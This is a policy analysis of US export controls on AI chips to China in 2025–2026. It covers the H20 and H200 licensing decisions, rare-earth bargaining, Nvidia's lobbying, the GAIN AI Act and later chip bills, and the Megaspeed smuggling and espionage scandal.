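Dropping the rule did little for China, which American controls would have shut out anyway. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that policy toward China was softening. The change of government led to the withdrawal, and the deadline determined when it happened.

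BIS had promised a replacement rule, but a year later it still had not issued one, as Rosenbaum and Levitt noted in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that the press release counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the decision mostly added to exporters' confusion.

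### The H20 and the magnets

About five weeks before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the administration had tightened the controls on China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a stock-market filing by Nvidia (2025). The requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips, including AMD's MI308. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

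In the same month, China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. Washington had meanwhile suspended some American sales to China, including parts for jet engines and semiconductors (Fortune, 2025). After the London talks, China agreed to ease exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. The United States agreed to lift certain export controls and to stop trying to revoke Chinese students' visas. BIS removed its licence requirement for chip-design software in July.

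Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the H20 was part of this deal. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2025). He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was getting tougher. On 14 July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). Export Compliance Daily reported that week that Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

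Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. In June the talks were still going on, and a senator was asking whether the administration was trading away a security policy. By July the administration had made a concession that critics of China disliked, and it looked better if it had won something in return. Nvidia received its assurance about a month after the London talks, which fits a deal over magnets, but also only days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, so the timing does not settle the matter.

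It is less likely that officials restricted the H20 in April to trade the restriction away later. In Export Compliance Daily's report of 24 July, Lutnick recalled that the new administration had looked at the H20 and thought it too powerful to sell. He said the H20 had since become Nvidia's fourth-best chip, about level with Huawei's best, and the president was willing to sell it if relations with China were going well. The simplest interpretation is that officials adopted the control for security reasons and began using it as a bargaining tool once the talks started.

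The people making the decisions had also changed. The National Security Council's technology staff drove the policy in 2022, but in 2025 the Treasury and Commerce secretaries explained the H20 decision as part of a trade negotiation. Baumgartner and Jones would call this a change of venue, and it brought a change of image. Officials had described the H20 as a supercomputer risk in April, but by July they were treating it as something to exchange for magnets.

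Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected to the exchange itself. In a letter to Lutnick of 27 July, they argued that using export controls as commercial leverage "undermines their core purpose" and warned that it would show China that "critical guardrails are up for negotiation". If they were right, China had a reason to find more leverage before the next round of talks.

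### The affiliates rule and China's answer

A company on the Entity List could buy American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 by extending the restrictions to foreign affiliates at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, intended to apply worldwide. It also restricted certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

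Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, and the White House published the outcome on 1 November. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, six weeks after it took effect. In return, China suspended its measures of 9 October. It also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which in effect lifted some controls dating from 2023.

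This is the clearest case of counter-pressure in the history of the chip controls. Each government suspended its own measure in return for the other doing the same, for the same length of time, whereas the evidence of a trade over the H20 is what two officials said afterwards. Nothing suggests that the security problem had gone away, since a listed company could use an unlisted subsidiary just as easily in November as in September.

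It is less clear that the affiliates rule caused the Chinese controls. China is very unlikely to have prepared a package covering metals, diamonds and batteries in ten days. It more likely had the measures ready and was waiting for an occasion to use them, with the Busan meeting only weeks away. The affiliates rule may explain why China acted when it did, even if China already wanted such controls for other reasons.

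BIS suspended the affiliates rule instead of repealing it, so the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Squire Patton Boggs expected the rule to remain a bargaining tool for that reason, and warned clients that BIS could bring it back earlier with a short notice.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, Bessent said a two-month extension would give both governments "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". BIS published the extension on 9 November, the day the one-year suspension was due to end, and moved the end date to 10 January 2027. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) contains no assessment of whether Chinese affiliates had become more or less of a risk. BIS wrote that it had not considered the public comments on the original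 rule and would do so in later rule-making.

China announced its own extension the same day. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), China extended its waivers for critical minerals to 10 January, along with its suspension of port fees, a 24 per cent tariff and measures against more than two dozen American firms. The two sides were still working on a $60 billion package of tariff cuts. When the affiliates rule returns, if it does, now depends on talks that also cover farm goods and shipping.

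China's leverage has limits, however. The truce restrained Washington on affiliates but did not prevent every new control on chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before another Trump–Xi meeting, the Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but the meeting in Shenzhen went ahead and was friendly, though it left the chip disputes unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On 24 November, China made another concession, delaying until 27 January the return of its near-ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

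### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, four weeks after the suspension of the affiliates rule took effect. Only approved customers in China could buy the chip. AMD, Intel and other American companies could sell similar chips on the same terms as Nvidia, including the 25 per cent payment. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

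The evidence that the US allowed H200 sales in exchange for something from China is much weaker than the evidence for such a trade on the affiliates rule. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), says Washington and Beijing negotiated the arrangement, and the announcement did come soon after Busan. But the Busan terms that Squire Patton Boggs lists include no chip sales, and Trump did not name anything China had given in return. China was also slow to let its companies buy the H200, which would be odd if it had made concessions to get it. Huang's months of lobbying for the decision are another possible explanation.

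Under the BIS rule of 15 January 2026, sellers had to certify a long list of facts to get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips as good or better for American customers. BIS also capped the volume of each product sent to China and Macau at half of what the seller had shipped for use in the United States. A company that had sold 400,000 units of a chip to American users could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Lawyers differ on how to measure volume. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the cap in terms of total computing performance, while Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) suggests sellers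 may count either performance or units.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment, within the country, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller has stated. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country before they can go to China. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of chips in this performance range. He exempted those bound for American data centres, research and start-ups, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. ArentFox Schiff suggests that this may be how the government collects the 25 per cent payment without breaking the law against charging for export licences.

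The buyer must screen its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips over a network. The seller must give BIS a list of any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Morgan Lewis saw this as a significant departure, because BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not in itself an export, and wondered whether a broader change was coming. The remote-access rule made that change ten months later. So even while BIS was loosening the controls, it was collecting the kind of information it would need to tighten them elsewhere.

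The loosening was also geographically narrow. Chips sent to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial, as did sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company that applied for H200s to use in Shanghai could expect its application to be considered, but an application for the same chips in Malaysia would almost certainly fail.

Some exporters had doubted that the restriction on overseas operations still applied, because the Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing, had moved it to a different part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt call a rare weekend release, BIS issued guidance confirming that the restriction applied. But it told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice, and did not define "bona fide". Because the guidance confirmed an old rule after a year of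 ambiguity, it is little evidence of whether officials had changed their minds by May.

### Approved chips that Beijing held back

By mid-May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each licence covered up to 75,000 chips, for a maximum of about 750,000 in all, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Nvidia had not delivered any of them, because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month to try to break the deadlock.

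The first H200s reached China only in the summer. Stan reported the shipments in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) at the end of August, more than eight months after Trump's announcement. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne cites earlier Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, and that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. For most of 2026, then, Beijing limited Chinese purchases more than Washington did.

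### Would sales keep China dependent?

The administration's main strategic argument for selling chips to China was that this would keep the country reliant on American technology. Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Huang had made the same case to Trump in more polite terms. Developers build their software around the chips they have. According to this argument, if those chips are Nvidia's, Huawei loses the customers and revenue it needs to improve its own chips, and switching becomes more expensive every year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, used similar reasoning in a January 2026 press release from the bureau, saying the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

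This argument has some merit. In 2022 Gregory Allen warned that if the US banned only AI chip sales, Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers to local designers. But Lutnick defended H20 sales partly by arguing that the H20 was a modest chip that Huawei could already match. That defence did not apply to the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, which Trump approved less than five months later.

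Security analysts and former officials from the first Trump administration rejected the argument even for the H20. In a letter to Lutnick quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), they called the resumed sales "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military lead in AI. The disagreement is partly about what the H20 is good for. It is far from Nvidia's best chip for training models, but strong at inference, which means running a trained model. A government worried about how many AI systems China can operate would rank the H20 much higher than Lutnick did.

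The larger difficulty is that China can become dependent on American chips only if Beijing allows it. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered officials in China, where the opium trade is still remembered, and they told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. By January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, as Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Chinese leaders seem to have kept most of the chips out because they agreed with the administration that buying them would make China dependent.

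Chinese companies also had recent experience of losing access to Nvidia's chips. Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025 and restored it that summer, so any company planning a data centre around Nvidia's chips had to allow for another cut. The administration could answer that every H200 sold still takes a sale from Huawei, and that Chinese companies clearly want the chips, whatever Beijing prefers. So few H200s have arrived that neither side has much evidence from the sales.

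The dependence argument, whatever its merits, doesn't explain the timing, because it was just as available in April 2025, when the same administration restricted the H20. When the White House asked the public for ideas on AI strategy a month earlier, no major technology company dared to propose that China get leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World. China's hold on rare earths and Huang's access to the president did change between April and July.

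## How far do companies set the timing?

Nvidia lobbied for months before the H200 decision, but the US was also negotiating with China during that time, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered. The annual defence bill offers a clearer comparison. Senators put chip controls that Nvidia opposed into the bill in both 2025 and 2026. Negotiators dropped the 2025 measure that December, but the 2026 measures reached the House's final text.

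### Who gains and who loses from chip controls

Chip designers lose sales to export controls. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips, about a tenth of its revenue, but the new licence requirement stopped it from selling another $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*. A year later, much less current revenue was at stake. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) put H200 sales in China at under 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, noted that the research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent by the end of 2026. By then Nvidia was mainly defending the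 chance of future sales, which also depended on Beijing.

The interests of chipmaking equipment makers differ by country. One of the 2026 bills, the MATCH Act, would push allied governments to copy American limits on equipment sales to China. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML. An American toolmaker that has already lost a Chinese customer has less reason to object, because the bill would stop a foreign rival from taking the order.

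Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon buy AI chips in enormous numbers and rent out access to them. When chips are scarce, these companies compete for supply with Chinese buyers such as Alibaba, which is also a rival for cloud customers.

AI developers' positions are harder to predict from their commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI both need chips and compete with Chinese laboratories, so on commercial grounds both should favour controls. Anthropic does, citing national security. OpenAI belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group that campaigned against the 2026 bills. Membership does not prove that OpenAI wanted the campaign, but the two companies ended up on different sides despite their similar commercial positions, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power and develops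 models, which may be why it took no public position in 2025.

### What the companies spend

American companies disclose their federal lobbying every quarter. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on it in the first three months of 2026. Its filing mentions the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, and lists contacts with both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council. Four of its five lobbyists had previously worked in Congress or the executive branch.

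Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times its 2024 total, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is about 0.1% of what it earned from the H20 in one quarter, so Nvidia easily meets Olson's condition for campaigning alone.

Disclosed lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence over chip policy. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, but child safety and privacy were among its main concerns. Anthropic, a leading corporate supporter of chip controls, spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, with export controls among its main issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia, the leading corporate opponent of the controls, spent about $2.5 million in the same period, according to its own filing and the second-quarter figure in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures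 Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

Company filings don't show all of a company's lobbying. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he sat on the board. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The filings also don't put a dollar value on the time of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who sits on the White House's AI advisory council and can call the president.

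### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips that a company wanted to sell to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, led the bill, and its sponsors included prominent Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer. The version in the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more and some slower ones.

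Before applying for a licence, the seller would have had to advertise the chips publicly, allow Americans at least 15 business days to request them, and give priority to any who did. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for those chips or comparable ones, could not foresee the sale causing a backlog within 12 months, and was not offering the foreign buyer better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, pointed out that in late 2024 customers had reserved about 12 months of Nvidia's Blackwell production. With orders reserved that far ahead, Nvidia could hardly have certified that it had no backlog, so the priority rule would have worked much like a ban.

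The bill would also have let cloud companies that qualified as a "trusted United States person" send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, provided that they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, passed yearly checks and had little Chinese ownership. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill, and Amazon had joined them by mid-November 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Meta and Google took no position. investingLive (2025) reported that supporters liked the licence exemption. The exemption may have mattered more to Microsoft than the chip shortage did, since its finance chief had told investors in October that the company had been short of space and power, not chips.

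That remark appears in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), which opposed the bill even though Amazon and Microsoft are Brookings donors. The article argued that a foreign buyer would offer less if an American could take over the deal at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers could learn from public notices which sales to undercut. It also said the test of what a seller can "reasonably foresee" was too vague. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared the bill to the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia said the law was unnecessary because it would never deprive American customers of chips. If that was true, the certificate about backlogs would have been a small burden, so Nvidia's determined opposition suggests it expected to lose sales.

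David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure in September, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate kept GAIN in the defence bill, which it passed on 9 October by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version did not contain GAIN, so the negotiators who merged the two texts had to decide whether to include it. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported on 20 November that White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject GAIN.

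Huang came to Washington on 3 December and spoke to reporters outside the office of the House Speaker, Mike Johnson. News broke the same day that the negotiators had left GAIN out. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major win for Nvidia. Trump announced the H200 sales five days later. A separate limit on American investment in Chinese technology was still on course for the final bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), so the negotiators were not avoiding China measures in general.

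BIS still adopted part of GAIN in January 2026, when it required H200 exporters to make promises about American orders and factory capacity. Nvidia avoided the public notices and the right of first refusal, and the administration remained free to change the terms at any time.

### The chip bills of 2026

The next attempt consisted of three bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip licences, the Chip Security Act on tracking and the MATCH Act on equipment. In July 2026 senators moved to add all three to the next defence bill, a step that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described as an escalation in the technology rivalry with China.

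ITI wrote to congressional leaders on 3 September asking them to take the bills out. It argued that even an impression of growing government control over American technology would drive foreign buyers away. Anthropic supported the bills and left ITI over the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). The review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act had already shrunk from two years to 18 months, but ITI called even that "an eternity".

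Nvidia and AMD concentrated their lobbying on the executive branch. Mills, summarising a Politico report of 29 September, writes that both companies had stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, hoping the administration would get Congress to remove or soften the provisions. They made the familiar argument that cutting China off would speed up the development of China's own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due at the White House that day, a week after he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for Xi Jinping.

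By December Huang had stopped arguing openly against controls. The Senate Banking Committee had called him to testify about chip smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Huang (2026) wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job was to comply fully. He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, the principle behind the GAIN AI Act. But he endorsed no bill and still held that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. He seems to have accepted that stricter controls were likely without coming to want them.

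### When lobbying works

Divisions among companies do not explain why GAIN failed in 2025 while the 2026 bills advanced. Industry was more divided in 2025, when two of Nvidia's largest customers openly supported GAIN, than in 2026, when the main trade group spoke of a "broad consensus" against the bills, with Anthropic the notable exception.

The White House's position fits better. The White House asked Congress to reject GAIN in 2025, but in 2026, Axios reported, it gave technical assistance on the three bills before they went into the Senate package. Officials also advise on bills they dislike, so this didn't amount to an endorsement, but it was very different from asking members to vote no. The companies took their case to the White House in September, so they evidently thought it could still decide the matter.

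Huang still had access to the president. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that during his brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive in 2026, Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. Such access helps most with decisions the president can make alone, such as the H200 licences. Once a measure has broad support in both parties, the president has to use his influence with Congress to stop it, which is awkward to do for a company under suspicion.

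That suspicion was the other change. On 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that the spying allegations had made the laws more likely. At the hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Scott had approved the bills for inclusion that week, and by 9 December all three were in the House's final text, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). But the bills had entered the Senate package in July, so public attention cannot explain why they were first included.

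These are only two cases, and they differ in several ways, but they show that a company can affect timing without changing many minds. Nvidia and the White House kept GAIN out of one defence bill, and its supporters had to wait a year for the next. Issue One notes in its 2026 analysis that Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years earlier, so the company hit hardest by the October 2022 controls was poorly prepared to fight them. It built its Washington operation afterwards. Early rules may meet less resistance partly because the companies they affect have not yet organised.

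### Did economic interests shape the controls themselves?

Companies may also influence controls by changing what officials think the controls are for. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that US officials never defined the "weaponization" of AI that they wanted to prevent. They used compute as a stand-in because they could count chips and inspect data centres but could not easily measure intent or military effect. Controlling compute then became the goal. Because officials had not agreed on what the danger was, nobody had to show that a threshold was still safe before moving it, and debates about security turned into negotiations over market share.

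People who argue that companies set the timing cite the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department justified without discussing the misuse the rule was meant to prevent, and the H200 decision, which included a payment to the government. The change in performance limits also supports their argument. The ceiling that BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026 was more than four times its 2023 limit, but BIS did not claim that Chinese military use of AI had become correspondingly less dangerous.

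Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute rules favour companies that already own a lot of infrastructure. Large firms can afford reporting and secure facilities more easily than small laboratories, and regulators come to rely on them for evidence. GAIN's exemption for trusted American companies closely fits this description.

They propose defining weaponization by intent and demonstrated capability, testing systems for it, and updating thresholds as the results come in. This would make a reversal harder to justify but might not prevent one. The affiliates rule had a clear purpose, and the administration still traded it away for a year. Vague aims make it easier for commercial interests to loosen a rule, but they do not explain why officials loosened one in a particular month.

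### When AI developers ask for regulation

Some of the companies that would bear the costs of domestic rules are asking for legislation. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him.

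In November, Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments for leading developers, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

Anthropic's draft legislation, which Politico published on 16 October, was milder. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite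 it.

Leading the Future, a campaign group started in August 2025, opposes strict rules, mainly through elections. It started with more than $100 million, about twenty times what Nvidia spent on lobbying that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one light national framework in place of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two sides are closer on state laws than this spending suggests, since Anthropic's own draft would have overridden some of those laws. OpenAI's leaders have supported both sides, as its chief executive backed Amodei's September call while Brockman helps fund Leading the Future.

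Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase describes a regulated company shaping the rules to its own advantage. A company can do that by supporting rules its rivals cannot afford, or by keeping the rules on itself weak.

The charge that the plan would burden rivals is partly right. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost about the same whatever a developer's revenue, so they would be hardest on a challenger that has just reached the frontier. Dean Ball's warning that compute thresholds come to cover much smaller firms also applies. But the waiting period could give rivals two or three months to catch up. It would bind whichever company first built a much stronger model, and Anthropic is one of the most likely to do so.

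Amodei had answered a similar accusation from Sacks in October 2025 by pointing out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This reply is convincing about start-ups but less so about rivals of Anthropic's own size. The employees' letter is the hardest to explain as regulatory capture, because it favoured no company and many signatories presumably hold shares that would lose value if development slowed.

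The leaked bill is more open to criticism, mainly for regulating Anthropic lightly rather than for keeping out rivals. If evaluators need no licence, a developer may be able to choose a lenient evaluator, and a court test of imminent catastrophe would stop very few models. A few weeks later, Amodei asked for stronger powers in an essay. The change could reflect criticism of the draft, or the difference between what a company says in public and what it thinks Congress will pass.

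Sacks had also opposed GAIN, and in that case he sided with the world's largest chipmaker. His objections in the two cases fit a dislike of restrictions on American AI companies better than a concern that big companies have too much influence over the rules.

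## How did a smuggling and espionage scandal speed up chip controls in 2026?

In early November 2026 a scandal broke over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. They also alleged that a former Megaspeed executive, who had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had links to Chinese intelligence. A new chip rule was in force before the end of the month, and by 8 December three chip bills were in the House's final text of the annual defence bill. The bills and the main idea behind the rule were already months old when the scandal broke, so they did not originate with it.

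### What was already under way

In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. He told Congress that such rentals gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed his bill in January 2026, the same month BIS began asking H200 sellers to list remote users in China. Congress and the agency were therefore both looking at rented chips ten months before the scandal.

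Members of Congress had introduced versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act in both chambers over the previous year, Chow reported in July. News broke on 14 July that senators would fold all three into the defence bill. Within days the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan.

The defence bill was in trouble that month for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats had just blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill, which the Senate's Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass. By the summer, the chip measures had sponsors and a place in the defence bill, but that bill might not pass.

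The argument over chips continued through the autumn. On 23 September, while Xi Jinping was in Washington, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and two colleagues held a news conference to pressure Trump over the visit, Roll Call reported. Megaspeed was not yet a political issue.

### What officials knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including some in Malaysia. American rules had not clearly forbidden that business, but the company is accused of helping to move Nvidia chips into China in breach of the export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

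The Commerce and Justice departments published a joint account of the case on 16 November, which ABC News summarised. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed the executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's government has confirmed that it also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers.

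In May 2026, ahead of a trip to China, Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were among those who received a highly classified memo that warned about Huang's relationship with the executive. Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw the memo. Huang still travelled with the president to Beijing that month. China denies that the executive has links to its intelligence services, and Huang told Congress in December that he had shared no sensitive information.

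An indictment unsealed on 8 December accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The indictment does not name the electronics company the executive runs, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*. No court has yet tested the charges, and they became public too late to have prompted the November rule.

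### The Commerce Department's delay

Since the autumn of 2025, White House and intelligence officials had wanted Commerce to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. If Nvidia really had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a listing would have changed little for Nvidia, but it would have restricted other suppliers of American technology.

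A second Axios article, also published on 11 November, describes the delay in more detail. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) relies on six unnamed senior people, some of whom heard the discussions directly while others were only briefed on them. These sources say Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, while Commerce held back. They blame Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

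The November decision came two days after the midterm elections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The group then went to see the president. Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and told the group to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to come back with some options. Six days later, the sources said, Commerce had still not acted.

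A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims. Curi and Caputo cite a New York Times report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The joint statement gives a more ordinary reason for Commerce to have stepped back, that the Justice Department had taken over, and the two accounts could both be true.

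The best evidence for the delay is what Trump said on the record on 16 November, because anonymous officials in the middle of a scandal have an interest in blaming a colleague. Trump acknowledged the tension between the Treasury and Commerce, suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

That remark also makes it harder to blame Lutnick alone. One of the Axios sources said Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately and tried to change his mind. If he succeeded, Commerce was following the president's latest view rather than defying him. If Trump was determined to blacklist Megaspeed in May, he could have asked in June why it had not happened.

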